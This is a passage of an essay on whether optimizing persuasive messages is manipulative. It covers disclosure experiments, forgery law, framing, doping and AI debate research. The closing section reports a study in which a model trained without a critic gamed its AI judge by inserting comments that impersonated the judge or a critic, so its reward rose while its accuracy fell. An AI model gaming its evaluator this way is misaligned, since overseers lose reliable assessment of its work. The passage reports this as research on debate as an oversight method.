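In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a warning that comes closer than the label "written by AI" to explaining why a reader is seeing these words rather than others. They took real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to estimate which would appeal to people who score high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait. Each participant saw five ads that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Five of the matching ads came with a popup, which in its final version warned that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

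Across three studies with 1,767 participants, people rated the matching ads 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive on a five-point scale. The popup reduced that rating by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. The researchers suggest that some people may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad suited them. But the researchers measured things like whether people liked an ad or would click on it, so the studies can't show whether the popup changed anyone's political beliefs.

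A much smaller experiment suggests that telling people how a chatbot's messages are made can lower their ratings of its persuasiveness without much reducing its effect on their opinions. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset. In half the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to adapt its arguments. Halfway through the session, the researchers revealed that it could do this. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but their opinions kept moving toward its position about as much as before. This is weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and the disclosure always came at the midpoint, so the ratings may have dropped just because people were getting tired of the chatbot.

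### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the same AI label plus a card about the chatbot's purpose. The card said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal. The chatbot behaved as it did for everyone else. Opinions in this group moved only 6.3 points.

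The study is unusually useful because it measured belief, trust and fairness together:

| Outcome | Effect of the AI label alone | Added effect of disclosing the aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the chatbot's position (0–100) | +0.06 | −6.83 |
| Warmth toward the chatbot (0–100) | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Feeling that it tried to manipulate (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | No penalty | −0.34 |

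The figures in the first column are close to zero, while every effect in the second is statistically significant. So disclosure doesn't always damage trust while leaving belief unchanged.

The reason belief changed is less clear. Participants who saw the card also reported arguing back more in their heads. They may have discounted the chatbot's claims because of their source, or they may have checked the claims more carefully and found more wrong with them. Only the first would be a direct response to how the message was made, because in the second that information only prompts people to look more closely at the content.

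*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a reduction of similar size. In two experiments with 3,208 people, general warnings about AI persuasion reduced the change in attitudes and beliefs by about 46%. One experiment also tested a more specific warning, which reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general one. The estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the extra detail helped much. If a general warning works just as well, people may be reacting more to the idea of AI persuasion than to anything they have learned about a particular message.

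Disclosure had much less effect in a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). The 2,012 participants each chose an e-book to keep, most with a chatbot's help. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When the chatbot was instructed to promote these books, 61.2% of people chose one. When people were also warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

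It is unclear why the label failed here when the card about the chatbot's instructions worked. Shoppers may have disregarded the label because they are used to sponsored products and choosing the wrong book does little harm. They may also not have taken in the warning, since even in the labeled group, most people couldn't correctly say afterwards which books the chatbot had favored.

The same study tested what happens when people learn about the sponsorship after choosing a book. Participants could first keep their book or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the groups where the chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. This could be reasonable, because although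 the chatbot's enthusiasm was no evidence that a book was good, participants had also read its description. Some had chosen an unsponsored book anyway, so learning about the sponsorship gave them little reason to reconsider.

### When the evidence turns out to be fake

In the extreme case, learning how a message was made removes all its value as evidence. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them scores that had been fixed in advance. Even after the researchers admitted this, students with high scores went on rating their own ability higher than students with low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how beliefs can outlast their evidence, worked much better.

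One explanation is that the students had already thought of reasons why they might be good or bad at the task, and they still believed those reasons after the scores were discredited. A voter who has spent a week thinking about the pipe leaflet could likewise hold on to the reasons she came up with, though hers may be good ones.

More recent studies show that a debriefing can work well. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers had led 52% of participants to believe in an event that never happened. Right after the debriefing, 6.8% still believed in it, and 8% did three days later. *Debriefing works* followed people who had read fake news stories in an earlier experiment. A week after a detailed debriefing, they believed those stories less than before, and less than fake stories they hadn't seen. Some still remembered the events but no longer trusted the memory.

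Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of things that never happened, have been less successful. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In their first experiment, participants who had read beforehand that the video was a deepfake rated his guilt at 0.87 on a scale from −3 to 3, where zero meant "impossible to say". A comparison group, who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, rated it at −0.40. More than half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still cited its content as a reason to think him guilty.

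*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, with 1,250 people in each. The deepfake showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made people think the video was less reliable, but only partly reduced their belief that the politician was guilty. Even when the researchers also described the witness as a convicted fraudster, the video kept about half its influence.

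These experiments probably overstate how stubborn people are. The official and the politician existed only in the story, so participants had almost no other information about them, and some may have treated the video as a clue about the plot. In the hit-and-run study, the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so participants could reasonably remain somewhat suspicious. Both studies also gave the warning before the video, so they don't test what happens when people learn the truth about evidence they have already accepted. The debriefings did test that, and the people admitting the deception had carried it out themselves, which may be part of why participants believed them.

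Feelings about a person may be harder to correct than beliefs about whether a video is real. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to think deepfakes of politicians were real, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Even so, the bad feelings had mostly faded by the end of the week.

### When does a cause count against a belief?

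People don't seem to drop a belief just because someone has explained what caused it. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo told participants about Michael, who learns that a certain brain region is active when he thinks about one of his beliefs, such as that God exists or that germs cause disease. Participants rated how his confidence should change on a scale from −3 (much less confident) to 3 (much more confident).

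The average answer was 1.36 when the region was associated with true beliefs and −0.40 when it was associated with false beliefs. Surprisingly, participants also thought Michael should become more confident, by 0.83 points, in the neutral version, where he learned only that the region was active for beliefs on that subject. Later experiments suggested that people took a properly working brain region as a sign that the belief was true, even though nobody had told them that the region's function was to produce true beliefs. When they read that the activity reflected a defect, they thought Michael should become less confident. It made no difference whether the activity was common or rare.

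If people think about messages in the same way, the pipe campaign's testing may not bother them much, because in history B it worked as intended. A voter might regard it as normal campaigning and never ask whether it was good at finding the truth. This is a guess, since Plunkett and colleagues asked about mental processes, and mostly about what another person should believe.

### The missing experiment

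None of these experiments isolates selection for effect. The AI labels identify an author, and the sponsorship labels disclose a commercial interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr come closest, but their card disclosed an aim, a method and an instruction to hide the aim together. It didn't mention that their chatbot used the most persuasive instruction from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison, a contest much like the one in history B.

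A better test would give everyone the same pipe leaflet from a human-run campaign that openly says it wants new pipes. One group would learn nothing more. Another would learn that the campaign wrote 16 drafts and sent the one that persuaded the most test readers. A third would learn that the campaign wrote 16 drafts and picked one at random. The third group is needed because mentioning 16 drafts might itself put people off. If the researchers repeated this for many topics, the random draw would sometimes pick the winning draft, and for those topics both descriptions would be true.

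Half of each informed group should be told how the message was made before reading it and half afterwards, to separate the effects of closer reading from those of later discounting. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, so the five groups in this design would need about 2,500 people. Everyone would rate the campaign's honesty, the fairness of its methods, the amount of lead in the water and the case for new pipes.

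Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest to assume that a campaign can't undo the effect of testing its messages just by admitting to the testing. Even when the card quoted the chatbot's instructions, about half of the persuasive effect remained. Some of that remaining effect may be justified, since a message selected for effect can still contain good evidence. To find out how much, the researchers could give half of the participants the full survey of the town's taps. If those readers also became less sure about the lead, they would be discounting evidence that the testing could not have distorted.

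## Is an optimized message like forged evidence for a true claim?

An optimized message is partly like forged evidence for a true claim. Its tone and emphasis can mislead readers about what somebody found convincing, much as a forged reference misleads them about who wrote it. But the facts it states aren't forged, and the comparison weakens when readers check those facts or know how the sender chose the words.

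Critics of optimized messages have good reason to compare them to forged evidence, because forgery is clearly wrong even when the claim it supports is true. Suppose a detective plants a bloody knife in the flat of a man who did commit the murder. Or suppose a town official makes up lead readings for 50 kitchen taps, and a proper survey later finds almost the same levels. The jury and the town both end up believing something true, but hardly anyone would say that this excuses the detective or the official.

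### When the truth is no excuse

Courts sometimes refuse evidence because of how someone obtained it, even if it is probably true. The U.S. Supreme Court stated this rule clearly in *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961). In 1954, police in New Haven, Connecticut, questioned a man named Rogers for six hours about a fatal shooting, and he denied the shooting. An assistant police chief then pretended to telephone other officers and tell them to be ready to bring in Rogers's wife. About an hour later, he indicated he was about to have her arrested, and Rogers confessed.

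The trial judge let the jury hear the confession, partly because he thought the trick had "no tendency" to produce a false one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should instead have asked whether the police had broken Rogers's will to resist, and answered "with complete disregard" of whether Rogers had told the truth. The Court based this rule on the state's duty to prove guilt with evidence "independently and freely secured", not on the unreliability of coerced confessions, though it accepted that they are sometimes unreliable. In many earlier cases, it had overturned convictions even though other evidence left little doubt that the confession was true. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the Court said that basing a conviction on a coerced confession violates due process even if there is enough other evidence to convict.

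So a respectable legal rule can judge evidence by how it was obtained, regardless of whether it is true. But the rule helps less to explain what is wrong with a leaflet, because the police wronged Rogers, not the jury. A court would have to exclude the confession even if it knew how the police had got it, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken about the confession's origin. The voters in the pipe example are in the jury's position. The test readers are closer to Rogers, but the campaign didn't bully them.

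### Lies about the document itself

Forgery is a closer comparison, because a forger deceives the audience about where something came from. Under the UK's *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, it is a crime to make a "false instrument", usually a document, intending that someone will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's disadvantage. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Forgery*, explain that a document full of lies isn't necessarily a false one. It must, in an old legal phrase, "tell a lie about itself". If a job applicant invents a qualification in his application letter, the letter isn't a forgery, because it really is from him. If he writes a reference in his employer's name, the reference is a forgery. By the same reasoning, the reference would be a false document even if he had the qualification it mentioned.

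The Law Commission, whose recommendations led to the Act, described this in terms of two messages. In a cheque, the first message is that the document is a genuine cheque, and the second is an instruction to the bank to pay a certain sum. The forger falsifies the first message so that people will act on the second.

The truth of a claim is rarely a defense to forging evidence for it. Someone who forges a letter praising his own products to win a contract may be guilty even if, as Ormerod and Laird put it, they "are in fact the best and the cheapest". The law makes an exception for people who are only claiming what they are already legally entitled to. In a 1910 case, a man named Parker couldn't get back £3 he had lent, so he sent the borrower a letter that seemed to come from the War Office, urging him to pay. Under the 1981 Act the letter would be a false document, but Parker would not be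 guilty of forgery, because the borrower had a legal duty to pay him. The pipe campaign couldn't use this defense, because nobody has a legal duty to vote for it.

The most relevant case here, and the hardest for lawyers, is that of a jeweller named Donnelly, who signed a valuation stating that he had examined certain items of jewelry. The jewelry didn't exist, and the valuation was part of a plan to defraud insurers. He used his own name, so nobody could be mistaken about the author. The Court of Appeal still upheld his conviction for forgery, because he had presented the valuation as made after an examination that never took place.

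Ormerod and Laird think this goes too far. They argue that if Donnelly's certificate was a forgery, then so is a begging letter whose writer falsely says he is homeless. They believe the decision in Donnelly conflicts with a later House of Lords ruling, though some courts have continued to follow Donnelly. Another legal scholar, R. Leng, argued that the certificate was more than a wrong valuation because it was falsely presented as based on an inspection.

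A complaint about the pipe leaflet in history B would have to resemble the case against Donnelly. The leaflet truthfully says that it comes from the campaign, so it could misrepresent itself only by seeming to come from a judgment that nobody made.

### What is wrong with the planted knife?

The detective's planted knife is bad evidence for three reasons. It misleads the jury about where it came from. If the detective would have planted it even on an innocent man, the jury can't learn anything about the man's guilt from it. And once people learn that detectives plant knives, they start to doubt the knives that honest detectives find.

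These faults don't always occur together. Suppose a detective plants knives only on people he knows to be guilty, and he is never wrong. His knives are excellent evidence of guilt, and a juror who knew his habits could reasonably convict based on one. But the actual jurors think the knife is a physical trace of the crime when they are really relying on the detective's opinion, so he has denied them the chance to ask how he knows.

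This detective corresponds to history D, in which a checker throws out every inaccurate draft before the campaign tests the rest. The check makes the leaflet reliable, but the leaflet may still misrepresent how it was made.

Evidence can also be worthless without misrepresenting its origin. Surveyors who honestly report readings from a meter stuck on "high" would have reported the same readings for clean water, but they haven't forged anything. Damage to trust doesn't define forgery either, since the surveyors' mistake may make people distrust the next survey, while a forgery that nobody ever discovers may do no damage. Forgery requires misrepresentation, so the comparison with optimized messages holds only if they misrepresent something too.

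### What tone and emphasis tell readers

The most plausible candidate is somebody's judgment. When an engineer puts the lead readings first and the cost last, her readers learn that she thinks the lead matters more, though she never says so. Her confident tone tells them how strong she thinks the case is. They have good reason to take notice, because she knows more about pipes than they do.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, similarly argue that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can be informative, because speakers don't choose at random. They suggest, for example, that people tend to describe a thing by whatever it has more of than usual, so a doctor who mentions a treatment's survival rate may be hinting that the rate is a good one. Many psychologists have called it irrational for patients to prefer a treatment when it is described by its survival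 rate rather than its death rate, because each figure follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie reply that patients can also learn something from which figure the doctor chose.

The argument takes one step of probability theory. Let "A" and "B" be two equivalent wordings, and let *C* be some fact that matters to the listener. If speakers are more likely to choose "A" when *C* is true,

P("A" | *C*) > P("A" | not-*C*),

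then hearing "A" should make the listener more confident of *C* than hearing "B" would:

P(*C* | "A") > P(*C* | "B").

The order of a leaflet works in the same way. Suppose engineers who think lead is the strongest reason for new pipes open with the lead readings 80% of the time, and other engineers do so 20% of the time. A voter initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineer considers lead the strongest reason. After seeing a leaflet that opens with the readings, she should raise this to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. In history B, however, the campaign chose the order based on test readers' reactions. If those reactions are unrelated to what an engineer would find important, the opening is not evidence of the engineer's view, and she should stay at 50%. If she reads the campaign's leaflet as though an engineer had written it, she will be 30 percentage points too confident about what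 engineers think, even though every sentence is true and identical to the engineer's.

This gives a specific meaning to Frankfurt's idea of a counterfeit whose only fault is how it was made. The campaign has counterfeited the sign of an expert's judgment.

There is evidence that people read choices of form as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants interpreted the default, the option people get if they do nothing, as the policymaker's recommendation. They had some reason to, since participants who were willing to donate their own organs were more likely to make donation the default when they played the policymaker.

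In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy (2022) uses this idea to defend nudges. He argues that they typically work as implicit recommendations, and that a recommendation is real evidence. He classes it as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about other evidence. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, each has a reason to doubt her own arithmetic, even though neither has found a mistake. On Levy's view, people who respond to a nudge are usually weighing evidence of this kind, so the nudge doesn't bypass their reasoning.

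If emphasis is evidence, though, it can also mislead. One of Levy's examples is the small advantage that candidates get from appearing first on a ballot. Most places decide the order by drawing lots, so voters who take it as a recommendation are mistaken. An official who deliberately put his favorite first would be exploiting the same habit. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but warns that a designer can rely on that reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends.

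A message designed for its effect can still accurately show what its sender wants. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, asked 146 students to imagine that they preferred one of two restaurants and to pick a text message to a friend. About 88% picked the one saying they would be at their preferred restaurant unless the friend objected. They chose the wording to get their way, but it also showed what they wanted. The pipe leaflet is equally accurate about what the campaign wants. It can mislead readers only about which reasons an informed person finds weighty and how sure that person is.

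McKenzie and colleagues also describe a game, devised by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, in which one player repeatedly set a default for another. When the players' interests matched, the first player chose the best default 98% of the time. When their interests conflicted, the figure fell to 56%, which is close to chance. The second player could therefore learn a lot from the default when their interests matched, but almost nothing when they conflicted.

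### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Fakes can also make genuine signs less useful. Don Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that this is happening to video. A recording of a bribe is good evidence because it is much more likely to exist if the bribe took place. As fakes become easier to make, that difference shrinks and real videos carry less information. Regina Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that fakes can also make ordinary testimony less reliable. People are more careful about what they say when a recording might contradict them, and that pressure weakens if they can dismiss any recording as a fake.

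Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured a similar loss in job applications. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. Their data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool for writing proposals at the click of a button. Employers couldn't directly see who had used it.

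The researchers had a language model grade proposals on nine questions. Five were about how well the proposal was tailored to the job, for example whether the writer had clearly read the post, and these counted double. The other four covered skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
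|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 (11.88 with the site's AI tool) |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each additional point, among hired workers | 1.58 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay for tailoring, though apparently not for good grammar or a professional tone. Tailoring helped employers judge effort they couldn't see, since workers who spent longer on an application tended to write a more tailored proposal and were also more likely to do the job well. After ChatGPT, effort still predicted good work, but a tailored proposal was no longer a reliable sign of effort. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less time.

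Galdin and Silbert stress that a proposal someone writes in under two minutes reveals little about ability by itself. Proposals were informative only because better workers tended to send better ones. To estimate how much this mattered, they simulated the pre-ChatGPT market as if proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker workers. The loss fell mainly on able workers, who could no longer show that they were good.

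Workers had always written proposals to get hired, so it would be wrong to call the older ones sincere and the newer ones forged. Tailoring was informative because it took effort, and took able workers less effort than others. This explanation goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signaling. A tool that removes the effort can make tailoring uninformative even if nobody tests drafts to see which works best and every proposal is accurate. The study is therefore good evidence that easily produced persuasive writing can erode trust, but it doesn't show that each AI-written proposal is misleading.

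### Where the comparison breaks down

A forged reference is worthless once the forgery is discovered, because its value depended entirely on who wrote it, whereas a reading for lead from an honest survey keeps its value whoever prints it. The leaflet contains some material that readers can check and some that they have to take on trust, such as its confident tone and the order of its points. Only the second kind can be counterfeit. (Leaving out inconvenient readings is a separate problem, as the example of the ten tests showed.) A voter who looks up the survey hardly relies on the leaflet's tone, but one who glances at the leaflet on the way to vote may rely mostly on that.

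Most people also expect a campaign to choose its words carefully. A forger must intend someone to accept the item as genuine, which is why stage money is not a forgery. If voters don't treat the order of the points in a campaign leaflet as a sign of what engineers think, the campaign hasn't faked that sign. This is a good defense of a leaflet with a campaign logo at the top, but a poor one for a message that leads people to expect someone's own judgment, such as a letter from a neighbor, a doctor's advice, or a chatbot's reply to a user who has asked what it honestly thinks.

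The expectation also does harm, because readers who assume that somebody tested every leaflet will discount the engineer's along with the campaign's. She is then in much the same position as the able workers on Freelancer.com, since readers can no longer tell how much weight she really gives the lead readings.

The comparison also risks counting too much as forgery, which was the objection to Donnelly's conviction. If a text is counterfeit whenever it seems more heartfelt than it is, then most closing speeches by defense lawyers and many thank-you notes are counterfeit. The charge of forgery is most convincing when readers have a particular reason to rely on the writer's judgment, as insurers rely on a jeweller's.

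Disclosure is the hardest problem for the comparison. Suppose the leaflet has a line at the bottom saying "We tested 16 versions of this leaflet and sent you the one that persuaded the most people." Some readers may still be swayed by its emphasis, as participants in the disclosure experiments were by a chatbot that had announced its aim. But the campaign hasn't misled them about where that emphasis came from, so by the standard of forgery it has done nothing wrong. On the "careless" version of Klenk's view, the leaflet is still manipulative, because the added line doesn't change why the campaign chose this draft. Anyone who thinks the disclosed leaflet is manipulative therefore needs a reason other than forgery.

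The complaint about trust still applies after disclosure. If every applicant on Freelancer.com admitted to using an AI tool, employers still couldn't tell from a tailored proposal who was good at the job. But the able applicants and the engineer can make that complaint, not the voter who read the leaflet.

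## Is optimizing a message an unfair advantage, like doping?

Optimizing a message can give a speaker an unfair advantage over a rival, but that advantage doesn't make the message manipulative. If both sides in the pipe vote tested their leaflets equally well, neither would have an advantage, but voters would get two optimized leaflets instead of one.

The comparison with doping is appealing because critics accept that a sprinter on steroids runs fast and that the campaign's leaflet gives good reasons, but they object to how the sprinter got fast and how the campaign produced the leaflet.

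### The case against doping

The simplest objection to doping is that it breaks rules the athletes agreed to. Even the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who wants different rules, told Nautilus that athletes who break the current ones should be banned. But the objection doesn't explain why sport should have such rules. In *Allow Drugs in Sports*, Fost complains that the charge of rule-breaking rests on incoherent arguments for the rules.

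Another argument for the rules is that access to drugs is unequal, so doping rewards athletes with money and good doctors. There is also the argument that doping pressures rivals to risk their health to keep up. The bioethicist Thomas Murray argued in the 1980s that once some athletes use drugs, the rest have to take the same risks, accept a disadvantage or leave the sport.

The last argument is about what a contest tests. The philosopher Robert Simon described sport as a mutual quest for excellence, and objected that drugs make the result depend partly on how well an athlete's body responds to them. According to *Bioethics and the soft power of sport*, Sigmund Loland also finds the usual appeals to fairness and health insufficient as a case against doping without an idea of what sport is for.

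People in sport don't all agree that doping is always wrong. *Research in the “Games Bubble”* surveyed 402 athletes, support staff and others at the 2025 Asian Winter Games. About 69% said that deliberately using prohibited substances to improve performance was always wrong, and the rest accepted it in at least some circumstances.

### The case for allowing it

Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton (2004), in *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport*, argue that officials should permit drugs that are safe enough and test athletes' health instead. For example, officials could limit the proportion of red cells in an athlete's blood and let athletes reach that limit by training at altitude or taking a drug. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Savulescu and Foddy deny that enhancement is against the spirit of sport. In *Good sport, bad sport* (2004), they also suggest that drugs could "even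 nature's odds", since some athletes are born with advantages that others can't get by training.

Bans can also make doping more dangerous. *Current anti-doping policy* describes how athletes switched from an injected steroid with few side effects to oral versions that were more harmful but harder to detect because they left the body faster.

The first Enhanced Games, a competition that allows doping, weakened some of these arguments. *Watching risk* points out that athletes still need money for safer, doctor-managed drug programs, so allowing doping doesn't make access equal. Some of the substances used at the Games were also undisclosed, which makes it hard to rely on medical supervision.

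### From steroids to leaflets

The argument that optimizing a message breaks the rules, as doping does, mostly fails for political messages, because testing them is legal and common. Swayable, a company that sells such tests, says it ran them for the "overwhelming majority" of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025. Testing isn't cheating when the rules allow it and rivals expect it, though it would be if both sides had agreed not to test.

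Unequal access is a better objection. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied 146 advertising experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes their conclusion that it is hard to predict which ads will persuade people, that experiments help, and that the gains go mainly to campaigns with enough money to show the winning ads widely. Free testing therefore wouldn't remove the inequality, because a group that can afford only 500 leaflets gains little from finding the best version.

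Skill is unequal too, and practice may not close the gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 top competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

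But this argument isn't specific to optimization. A rich campaign that mailed the engineer's untested leaflet to every household would also have an advantage over a poor one. Optimization can even reduce inequality, as when an engineer who writes badly uses a language model to compete with a gifted speaker. Savulescu and Foddy's point about nature's odds applies to her as well as to athletes.

### A race that nobody wins

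Suppose that if only one of two campaigns optimizes its leaflet, it gains three points in the vote and its rival loses three. If both optimize, the effects cancel. Suppose also that the burden of optimizing is as bad for each campaign as losing one point, and that each optimized leaflet puts one unit of a different kind of burden on readers, such as time spent working out what it leaves out.

| | "No" campaign doesn't optimize | "No" campaign optimizes |
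|---|---|---|
| **"Yes" campaign doesn't optimize** | Yes 0, No 0, readers 0 | Yes −3, No +2, readers −1 |
| **"Yes" campaign optimizes** | Yes +2, No −3, readers −1 | Yes −1, No −1, readers −2 |

A campaign is two points better off if it optimizes, whatever its rival does. It gets +2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't optimize, and −1 instead of −3 if the rival does. So both optimize, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The campaigns would benefit from an agreement to stop, but each would be tempted to break it, and cheating could be hard to detect because a tested leaflet can look exactly like an untested one.

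Murray's argument therefore still holds, and in one way it is stronger here than in sport. Defenders of doping can say that competent adults should be free to risk their own health. In the pipe vote, the campaigns choose to optimize, but the harm falls on readers, who were not consulted.

The argument depends on the competition doing some harm. If test readers prefer drafts that explain the lead readings clearly, competition could give everyone clearer leaflets. The readers' figures in the table would then be positive, just as customers benefit when shops compete to cut prices. Experiments suggest a worse result for AI, since methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

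### What is the contest for?

Simon's argument is the hardest to apply to persuasion, because people persuade in several kinds of contest that don't all test the same thing.

Formal debate is the form of persuasion most like sport. Organizers often assign the sides, so the winner is the better debater, not necessarily the person who is right. Coaching and practice are fair because they build the skill that the contest measures. A student who secretly reads out rebuttals from a language model is cheating, because they aren't using that skill.

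A jury trial, unlike a race, is meant to reach the right verdict. Lawyers rehearse their speeches and sometimes try them out on mock juries. American lawyers also get some say in who sits on the jury, and an old saying among them is that "the case is won or lost in jury selection". People tolerate this partly because the other side can do it too and a judge enforces the rules of evidence. But while a runner can lose fairly to a faster one, a trial has gone wrong if an innocent defendant is convicted because the prosecutor was more skillful than the defense lawyer.

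An election for office is partly a test of the candidates' skill. A candidate's speeches may be some evidence of how she would do the job, since politicians have to persuade people. The vote on lead pipes has no candidate to assess. The voters are trying to make a good decision about their water, and the skill of the two campaigns matters only if it helps them do that.

In trials and referendums, then, the objection must be that a speaker won by something other than the merits of her case. That is a serious complaint, but it applies as much to a speaker who wins because she has a lovely voice as to one who wins by optimizing her message.

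### Methods that favor the truth

In Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric because bad people can punch as hard as good people. He thinks emotional rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. His example of an asymmetric weapon is logical debate between people who listen to each other in good faith.

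Alexander doesn't tell people to give up symmetric weapons, since their opponents won't. But he warns that if they rely only on these weapons, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence."

True statements can also be used symmetrically. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking.

Whether testing drafts favors the truth depends on the test readers. If they accepted only sound arguments, testing would help only a campaign that had some. But in the earlier example of a voter who sometimes accepts unsound arguments, writing 16 drafts barely helped a campaign with a true claim, while it made a campaign with a false claim almost certain to succeed. So testing can help false claims more than true ones.

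*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when language models argued than when humans did, and suggests this advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. When people had little confidence in their own view, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is more encouraging because it found that models argued best for what they believed, though this helps the audience only when those beliefs are right.

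### What happens when both sides optimize?

An opponent who points out mistakes could restore truth's advantage. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, by having two of them compete in a zero-sum debate before a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that systems trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

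The best-known early test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. Debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The debaters used best-of-16 sampling, as in history B, with another model choosing the most persuasive draft. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single advocate for either the right or the wrong answer, and 88% after a debate. As the models became more persuasive, judges did better with debates and worse with single advocates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar pattern with training, which raised judges' accuracy by about four percentage points in debates but not with single advocates.

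These judges relied on the debaters to show them the text, so some of the benefit came from seeing useful quotations. Results have been more mixed when judges can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges saw the whole of each coding problem or logic puzzle. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges tended to take the critic's word and check less.

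Humans did benefit from debate in a study by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. After a conversation with a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group gained about 16 points but had started lower, so it finished about nine points ahead. Results for AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The debaters had instructions to persuade but no special training for it.

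In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained both sides of a debate. One model learned to solve math problems and to criticize solutions, and a weaker model judged the result. When the researchers trained the model only to solve problems, without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy didn't collapse, and it peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training with an answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

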